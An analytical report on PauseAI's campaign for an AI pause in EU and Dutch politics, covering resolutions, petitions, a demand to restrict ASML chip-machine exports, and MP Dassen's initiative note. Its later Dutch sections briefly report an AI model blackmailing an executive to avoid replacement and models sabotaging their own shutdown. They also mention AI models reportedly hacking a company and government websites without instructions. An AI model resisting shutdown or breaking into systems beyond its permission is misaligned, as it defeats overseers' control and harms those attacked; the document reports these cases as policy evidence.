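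On 12 November the Parliament adopted a resolution, by 405 votes to 133 with 60 abstentions, that called for an international agreement on technologies that affect global security. The resolution was mostly about the use of AI in EU institutions and democratic processes. According to The Brussels Times' *MEPs push for stricter AI oversight in European democracy and governance* (2026), MEPs also wanted to "scale up European technology". A day later EU leaders in Dublin discussed how to boost Europe's AI industry while dealing with its risks, Euronews' *EU leaders debate benefits and dangers of AI at Dublin summit* (2026) reported. European politicians evidently see no contradiction in asking for both a treaty and a bigger industry, which makes an agreement on inspections possible but probably not a pause.

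### PauseAI's theory of public pressure

PauseAI thinks politicians who accept its arguments do so little about them because acting is politically risky and voters aren't asking for it. Its leaders give the hypothetical example of an MEP who hears an excellent briefing on catastrophic risk and more or less believes it, but does nothing. Acting would use up political capital and put her in conflict with an industry that her own government is courting. None of her voters write to her about AI, so she can ignore the issue without losing support. If they had been writing steadily for six months, she could act on the same briefing and defend her decision to colleagues.

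Fournes, who used to work in quantitative finance, compares politicians to fund managers, who keep their clients after a loss unless they were alone in losing money. A politician who warns about extinction before it is respectable takes a similar risk of being wrong alone. PauseAI wants to make the warning respectable by showing politicians that a large, organised group of voters shares it. It leaves most of the briefing and drafting to policy groups such as ControlAI.

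PauseAI's leaders say they saw the problem first-hand in Brussels, where Bricmont agreed with them but asked for more public support. In the same appeal, they make the stronger claim that an MEP "could not act without public support". Neither remark is in PauseAI's report of the day, which quotes Bricmont as saying that political momentum was gathering towards a moratorium. She may well have said all of this, perhaps in private. But asking campaigners to find more supporters is also a polite way for a politician to avoid promising anything, so one conversation is weak evidence for the theory.

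Readers of the appeal cited the American government's one-off ban on Fable, an Anthropic model, as a counterexample because no mass movement had demanded the ban. Fournes conceded that the claim "policymakers won't make any move without a public constituency" was too strong and said PauseAI had not meant to make it. He made the narrower claim that politicians would not sustain a binding, durable and international pause without organised support, because it would require such large sacrifices from governments and companies.

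The European evidence fits the narrower claim better. There is no sign that voters forced MEPs to sign the 2023 letter, call for red lines or pass the November resolution, but none of those steps required them to give up much. PauseAI's leaders acknowledge that countries agreed to earlier moratoria, such as the one on human cloning, without a strong constituency behind them. They think AI is different because companies and governments have much stronger incentives to continue developing it.

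The appeal lists four objections to PauseAI's work. Public opinion may have little influence on such a decision, a strong enough movement may be impossible to build in time, a mass movement may drift into general hostility to AI, and a pause may be unachievable. PauseAI answers the second objection with its record, including a campaign in early 2026 in which twelve chapters sent thousands of emails to representatives in fourteen countries. This shows that it can mobilise supporters, but not how the representatives responded. PauseAI answers the last objection by arguing that a pause seems impossible partly because everyone assumes it is. That may be true of some politicians, but Kratsios was describing a policy his government had chosen, not one it felt resigned to.

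The worry about drift has some support from PauseAI's own volunteers. In the comments under *Existential AI safety needs an effective social movement*, a founding director of PauseAI Australia estimated that about half of those who join are much less interested in extinction than in other risks or grievances. Another reader, who had attended the London march, complained that PauseAI's speaker there did not mention extinction. The reader also disputed PauseAI's claim that people at the closing assembly "converged on the pause ask of their own accord", and said the organisers had agreed on it beforehand.

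PauseAI relies on a licence for its name, a code of conduct and a single clear demand to keep its chapters focused on its aims. A reader raised another danger, that more skilled political operators would take over any movement it built. AI companies might, for example, get a place on the panel that decides which research is allowed, then block their competitors and continue their own research. Fournes's colleagues took this seriously and answered that a precise demand is harder to subvert than general anger. But a precise demand also attracts fewer people. Transformer's *The AI safety movement needs normies* argued that hedged demands for a conditional pause "can only rally so many people", and Transformer's *Will AI safety become a mass movement?* said the climate movement succeeded partly because it linked long-term risk with immediate harms such as traffic pollution. PauseAI has tried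 this with a campaign on jobs, which will bring in more of the people its Australian director described.

A critic in *What are some criticisms of PauseAI?* objected that PauseAI, unlike the climate movement, cannot point to a scientific consensus. The objection is fair, although it is somewhat weaker now that the heads of AI companies are also issuing warnings.

A potential donor, commenting under *Existential AI safety needs an effective social movement*, raised the hardest question for a European campaign. The donor thought PauseAI's strategy was close to the best available but had not given money, because frontier AI is made in the United States and, to a lesser extent, China, where PauseAI's federation does not operate. An Australian volunteer replied that other countries can press both governments. He had put the chance of a treaty at about 15% when he started and had since raised his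 estimate. The donor accepted that countries influence one another but guessed that a treaty was three times as likely to succeed if it began with American politicians. Nobody has good evidence for that number, but a treaty effort that begins elsewhere seems bound to have a lower chance of success, and PauseAI's leaders have not said how much lower they think it is.

### Money and follow-up

PauseAI's leaders say it has spent less than $600,000 since 2023. In mid-2026 they expected their funds to run out in October. They asked for $300,000 a year to keep the executive team and two training conferences going, about $1 million to grow as planned, or $3.5 million to expand much faster. Fournes then reported a donation that would fund two more months, and said PauseAI would return to a volunteer-run structure if its money nearly ran out.

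One reader suggested that PauseAI's biggest weakness might be its low reputation, since a Future of Life Institute statement on superintelligence had drawn far more support than a similar PauseAI statement. Fournes blamed the gap on PauseAI's smaller reach and noted that the institute had spent $17 million in 2024. He also said that people like Yoshua Bengio deliberately keep some distance from PauseAI to protect a middle-ground position, which somewhat supports the reader's point.

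PauseAI's French chapter called a march for 14 November from the American embassy in Paris to the Chinese one to demand a treaty (Boero, 2026, *Une marche pour arrêter la course l’IA va traverser Paris*). In *Extinction Rebellion Targets Downing Street Over AI*, Mills (2026) put attendance at a PauseAI rally on 21 November at around 1,000, which would be more than three times that of the London march in February. Neither event is good evidence of the international organisation's finances, because the chapters are starting to raise their own money and the French one already pays its own staff.

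Within weeks, the Brussels weekend had led participants to found PauseAI Belgium, run large events in Czechia and begin exploring lawsuits over governments' negligence on AI risk. PauseAI UK reported that several attendees had since met their own MEPs, but it did not name the MEPs or say what came of the meetings. Later in 2026, Fournes told supporters to "drop everything" and contact journalists and politicians. He had specific requests for Washington and London, and wrote that governments elsewhere should act within their own borders and press the United States to join. He did not repeat the demand that the EU open negotiations.

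WeMove Europe, a campaigning organisation with more than 700,000 supporters, brought that demand to a wider public. In August 2026, after reports that an AI model from Meta had hacked a real company, the group drafted a petition to the Commission, the Parliament and the member states. A trial version, WeMove Europe's *Stop rogue AI tech!* (2026), named no partner organisation and asked them to "legislate a pause" in developing the most dangerous systems until developers could prove to independent evaluators that the systems were safe.

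The later version, WeMove Europe's *AI should serve us, not tech billionaires!* (2026), carries PauseAI's logo under the words "In partnership with". WeMove does not say whether PauseAI contributed wording, money or signatures. The new text asks the EU to lead international efforts towards a temporary pause instead of legislating one, and it mentions a global treaty, which the trial version did not. These changes bring it closer to PauseAI's position, and PauseAI may have suggested them.

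WeMove's petition calls for a temporary pause on the most powerful AI "until a global treaty is drafted", whereas PauseAI wants the treaty to impose the pause and keep it in place until developers can show that their systems are safe. The petition also calls for stronger data protection and for AI that serves the common good rather than investors' profits, so someone could sign it without having thought about extinction.

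## Dutch parties, parliament and the demand to restrict ASML

PauseAI has published very little about any contact with Dutch politicians, although it began in the Netherlands and might be expected to know politicians best there. The country also matters to a campaign for a pause because ASML, a company in Veldhoven near Eindhoven, is the only maker of the machines that print the most advanced AI chips. PauseAI has protested about ASML.

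### PauseAI's Dutch contacts and protests

Neither PauseAI's account of its latest Amsterdam protest nor its policy plan for 2024 and 2025 names any Dutch politician or party that the group has met. The plan, on PauseAI's legal page, lists seven kinds of activity, including protests and training volunteers to be better advocates, but not meeting politicians.

Someone in the group may still have met or written to an MP. A conversation with an MP is more likely to appear in the MP's diary than on a campaign's website. But any claim that a Dutch party was listening to PauseAI before the elections of November 2023 or October 2025 would need evidence such as a diary entry.

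PauseAI NL was founded later than PauseAI itself. Eight people registered for its founding event, held at the Amsterdam office of Effective Altruism Netherlands. A member of the German chapter shared his experience of talking to politicians about AI risks, and PauseAI's organising director taught participants how to pitch to different audiences. The chapter still had to work out its goals, which suggests it had not yet done much lobbying of its own.

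The earliest Dutch entry in PauseAI's list of protests is dated 11 August 2023 and gives no city, turnout or demand. The list also includes an international protest on 21 October but mentions no Dutch location. Both dates fell between the collapse of Mark Rutte's government in July and the election of 22 November. The list does not connect either protest with the election, though this would have been a good time to ask parties for commitments.

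Otto Barten, the secretary of the board of PauseAI's foundation, also founded the Existential Risk Observatory, a Dutch non-profit that tries to raise awareness of the danger of human extinction. His role in both makes it easy for them to cooperate, but it is not evidence that they lobby together. They are separate organisations, and a politician who met Barten through the observatory would not necessarily have heard PauseAI's demands.

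### From lithography machines to AI training

On 13 December 2025, about 25 people joined a protest in Amsterdam aimed at ASML and the Dutch government. PauseAI wanted the government to let ASML supply only customers who bind themselves to a moratorium on superintelligence and accept checks by an independent regulator. Those customers would have to demand the same of their own business customers.

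The idea is based on how developers get their computing power. To train a frontier model, a company runs tens of thousands of specialised chips together for weeks or months. Each chip holds billions of transistors, and manufacturers use light to print their patterns in a process called lithography. Shorter wavelengths can print finer patterns. ASML's extreme ultraviolet (EUV) machines use a wavelength of 13.5 nanometres, compared with 193 nanometres for the best machines of the previous generation. Manufacturers can still make fairly advanced chips on the older machines by exposing the same layer several times, but this is slower and produces more defective chips.

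Only a few companies buy EUV machines. The most important is TSMC in Taiwan, which manufactures most of the leading AI chips, including those designed by Nvidia. Nvidia's chips go to companies with large data centres, where developers such as OpenAI train their models.

If the Dutch government imposed PauseAI's terms, TSMC would have to accept the moratorium to get its next ASML machine, and would have to require Nvidia to accept it too. Nvidia would have to require the same of Microsoft, and Microsoft of OpenAI. The Netherlands, which has no leading AI developer, could then affect a training run in California that the AI Act does not reach.

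PauseAI argues that there are precedents, since ASML already blocks exports to China and Russia and has installed a remote shutdown for its machines. Governments were mostly responsible for the export blocks. The Netherlands, under American pressure, has kept EUV machines out of China since 2019 by withholding an export licence. Press reports in 2024 described a remote shutdown capability for use if China invaded Taiwan. So the Dutch government can decide who gets the machines, and ASML can probably stop some already delivered, but both powers are meant for dealing with hostile states.

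### Objections to the ASML demand

Export controls were designed to protect national security. EU law lets a member state restrict exports of sensitive goods on grounds of public security or human rights, and a government could try to argue that extinction is a matter of public security. Licensing officials already ask how a buyer will use a product. But the Netherlands would be restricting exports to friendly countries because of what a customer's customer might do with a chip, and ASML would have good reason to challenge that in court.

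The machines also make advanced chips for phones, laptops and ordinary servers. PauseAI says its terms would preserve uses of AI such as medical research and climate modelling, and they would if every customer signed. If TSMC refused, ASML would have to stop supplying it altogether, even for phone chips. The same type of AI chip can also be used to simulate proteins or to train a dangerous system. The conditions would therefore have to cover how each chip is used in the data centre, and the technology for checking that is immature.

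If ASML stopped selling EUV machines, the more than 200 it has already delivered would keep working, as would the chips in existing data centres. A ban on sales would slow the growth of computing power over several years, while developers found ways to do more with the chips they had. The Netherlands could act faster by stopping maintenance, because the machines depend on ASML's engineers, software and spare parts, but that would amount to threatening Taiwan's most important industry.

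The hardest objection is probably that the Netherlands does not control this technology alone. The light source comes from an ASML subsidiary in San Diego and the mirrors from Zeiss in Germany. American parts give the US government legal leverage over ASML's exports, which it has used against China and could use to resist a Dutch moratorium. It could also retaliate in trade or defence. A country that feared losing access to ASML's machines would have a strong reason to fund a competitor, as China is already doing.

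The ASML demand only just fits PauseAI's promise never to ask for a unilateral pause. Every customer would face the same terms, but one small country would have to impose them, and the moratorium that customers would have to join does not exist yet. Control over lithography would be a useful way to enforce a treaty if the United States and China had signed one, but it looks like a much weaker way to make them sign.

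### What ASML and the government want

PauseAI's account of the protest does not mention a reply from ASML or the government. ASML's general position is that it follows the export rules governments set, but in 2024 its chief executive, Christophe Fouquet, complained that restrictions on sales to China were becoming harder to justify on security grounds and looked increasingly economically motivated. ASML also invested €1.3 billion in the AI developer Mistral in September 2025, two months after signing the industry letter that asked for a delay to the AI Act.

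The government values ASML's position for almost the opposite reason to PauseAI. *De Nederlandse Internationale AI-Strategie*, its international strategy, calls the Dutch chip industry indispensable to the world's AI supply chain and a source of economic and diplomatic advantage. The strategy's three goals are competitiveness, less dependence on foreign technology, and responsible and safe use. It acknowledges that AI systems can behave unpredictably, but none of its goals is to slow development. The government also wants to secure access to the most advanced models. The foreign ministry (Ministerie van Buitenlandse Zaken, 2026) sent the strategy to parliament on 3 July with a covering letter that cited a papal encyclical as a sign of how intense the public debate had become.

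In June 2026 the Dutch lost access to Anthropic's Fable 5 and Mythos 5 models when an American export decision led the company to switch them off. The US had lifted the restriction by 31 August, when Aerdts (2026), the state secretary responsible for digital policy, told MPs that the Dutch government had received no warning and that Europe had no models of a comparable level. She did not expect much damage to Dutch businesses, because good alternatives had remained available, but she thought a similar decision could do more harm in future.

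Citing ASML as a model, MPs asked what the government was doing to develop more technology that other countries depend on, to make them less likely to cut the Netherlands off from AI. Aerdts answered with plans to make the country more competitive. She also said the Netherlands had expressed provisional interest in a European project, led by France and Germany, to build frontier AI systems. In this debate ASML is leverage for getting more powerful AI. Using it to restrain AI would mean giving up some of that leverage, so PauseAI would have to persuade ministers that the danger outweighs the access they are afraid of losing.

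### Where Dutch parties stand

The clearest vote on AI rules came in September 2025, when the Tweede Kamer rejected a motion asking the government to seek a delay to parts of the AI Act. The parties in favour were the conservative-liberal VVD, Geert Wilders's far-right PVV, the farmers' party BBB, and the right-wing JA21 and FVD. The motion failed fairly narrowly, as these parties had won 72 of the 150 seats at the 2023 election. They won 68 at the October 2025 election.

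The economic affairs minister, Vincent Karremans of the VVD, had told MPs on 2 September that he had been asking other EU ministers and AI entrepreneurs what they thought of the Act. According to the Tweede Kamer's record of the debate, *Formele Telecomraad d.d. 6 juni 2025* (2025), he said a PVV member who considered the law undesirable had encouraged him to ask. "The lobby has reached me too," he added, describing its complaint that the EU was starting with regulation, as it often did.

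The vote does not reliably show what parties think about extinction, since an MP could oppose the delay because of discrimination by hiring software and have no interest in superintelligence. EU negotiators later agreed to postpone the duties for high-risk systems despite the vote.

In his *Initiatiefnota van het lid Dassen over kunstmatige intelligentie*, Laurens Dassen, the leader of the pan-European party Volt, tries to measure how much attention MPs pay to AI by counting their motions. He counts three on AI in 2022, out of 5,010 in total, and around 25 a year since. Over the same period, 916 motions were about asylum. Forty of the AI motions dealt mainly with opportunities, while 29 expressed some concern, and only eight of those 29 asked for regulation. Dassen classified the motions himself, to support his complaint about a lack of urgency, but the gap with asylum is too large to depend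 on his classifications.

The Christian democratic CDA, which is in the governing coalition, has shown some interest in the risks of AI. In February 2026 its MP Zwinkels asked about a news article that called a fast-growing autonomous AI assistant a "disaster waiting to happen". The published exchange, *Vragen van het lid Zwinkels* (Zwinkels and Aerdts, 2026), began with experts' worries about security. The answers did not come until the end of April, nearly three months later.

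### Dassen's initiative note

Dassen's note is closer to PauseAI's position than anything else in the Dutch parliamentary record on AI. It is an initiative note, a set of proposals that an MP asks the Tweede Kamer to debate and endorse, and it does not change the law. Dassen published it on 18 June 2026 and formally submitted it a week later, according to his covering letter, *Geleidende brief* (2026). He held Volt's only seat in the Tweede Kamer.

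He opens with an Anthropic experiment in which its model Claude threatened to reveal an executive's affair to avoid being replaced. The scenario was artificial, but he uses it to ask what would happen if people could not switch off an AI that ran the power grid. He also discusses AI systems that design their successors and cites a test in which eight of thirteen models sabotaged their own shutdown.

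He proposes starting with a coalition of medium-sized countries. He argues that because they are not racing to build the most powerful AI, they can agree on limits first and then try to bring in the United States and China. Ideally, this would lead to a treaty modelled on the nuclear non-proliferation treaty, with international oversight and bans on developing the most dangerous systems. Coalition members would keep forbidden technology out of their markets.

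Dassen writes that governments should regulate AI development and even stop it when policy cannot keep up with research. He does not use the word superintelligence or call for a general pause, though his proposal would have much the same effect as a pause if applied strictly. PauseAI wants a halt first and permission to continue later, whereas Dassen would let most development continue and forbid specific kinds. He also wants specialised systems, such as those for cancer research, to continue undisturbed.

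Dassen shares PauseAI's interest in ASML, but he would start with research. He wants the government to work with the company on ways to verify where powerful chips are and what they are used for. Registers could track who owns the chips, and sensors in data centres or security features in the chips could reveal large undeclared training runs. He compares this to inspections of nuclear sites. Export rules could then block access to the chips or attach verification conditions to them. That last step is close to PauseAI's demand, but Dassen also presents verification as a business opportunity worth hundreds of billions of euros. ASML would find that easier to discuss than losing customers.

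Dassen's note does not mention PauseAI, and nothing in it suggests that the group contributed. He cites The Future Society, an AI governance non-profit, on insurance, criminal liability and the Code of Practice, and he mentions US senator Bernie Sanders's call for a moratorium on new AI data centres. Nuclear-style treaties and chip controls are common proposals in AI governance, so he could easily have found them without PauseAI's help.

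Much of the note also runs counter to a pause. Its 17 proposals include a tax on companies that replace workers with AI, more public investment in European AI, and participation in an EU programme of giant computing centres. Dassen regrets that Europeans lost access to Fable and Mythos, because the loss put their companies at a disadvantage. PauseAI could support his treaty, but it would have difficulty supporting a plan to catch up with the American developers if that included building equally powerful systems.

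The government's reply of 25 September, *Reactie op de initiatiefnota ‘Hoe de politiek richting moet geven aan AI’* (2026), thanks Dassen and agrees that AI's impact will keep growing. It says the country should use the opportunities while keeping control of the effects. Ministers had been less enthusiastic about another of his proposals, an independent council of AI experts. In written answers to MPs, the economic ministry's Directoraat-generaal Economie en Digitalisering said it was still reviewing how to secure technical expertise within government and saw no need for a separate ministerial AI council. Aerdts, like Dassen, wanted to work with "middle powers", but for a different purpose, to gain access to advanced AI.

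Dassen got more attention in the chamber. During the two-day debate on the government's plans in September 2026, he devoted almost his whole contribution to AI and questioned other party leaders and Prime Minister Rob Jetten about it. Van Grieken, who runs the Dutch debating institute, recalled in *Denk ik aan AI, dan denk ik aan Laurens Dassen* that yet another question on the subject drew some laughter, but thought the single-minded approach had worked. Nieuws.nl's *Dassen krijgt bij Bontenbal steun voor regels voor AI* (2026) reported that Henri Bontenbal, leader of the CDA, a governing party, backed the idea of looking seriously at new rules. His support was some way short of backing a treaty.

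About a week later, news emerged that OpenAI models had tried, without instructions, to break into American government websites. Dassen told EenVandaag, in *AI doet steeds meer uit zichzelf* (2026), that AI belonged at the top of the political agenda and that he still saw too little urgency in the cabinet. An incident like this probably strengthens his case more than a protest by 25 people could, though it also makes people more willing to listen to the protesters.

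The Dutch cabinet's *Kabinetsvisie op Artificial Intelligence* (2026) followed on 6 November. It opens by acknowledging that AI could profoundly change the economy, the labour market and national security, and that this change is well under way. The cabinet says present choices will determine the Netherlands' position and how much influence it keeps over the technology. Three days later, Dassen's *Motie van het lid Dassen over een juridisch kader voor de aansprakelijkheid* (2026) addressed liability for damage caused by AI models. This is a much smaller request than a non-proliferation treaty, and the Netherlands could act on at least some of it without waiting for the United States.
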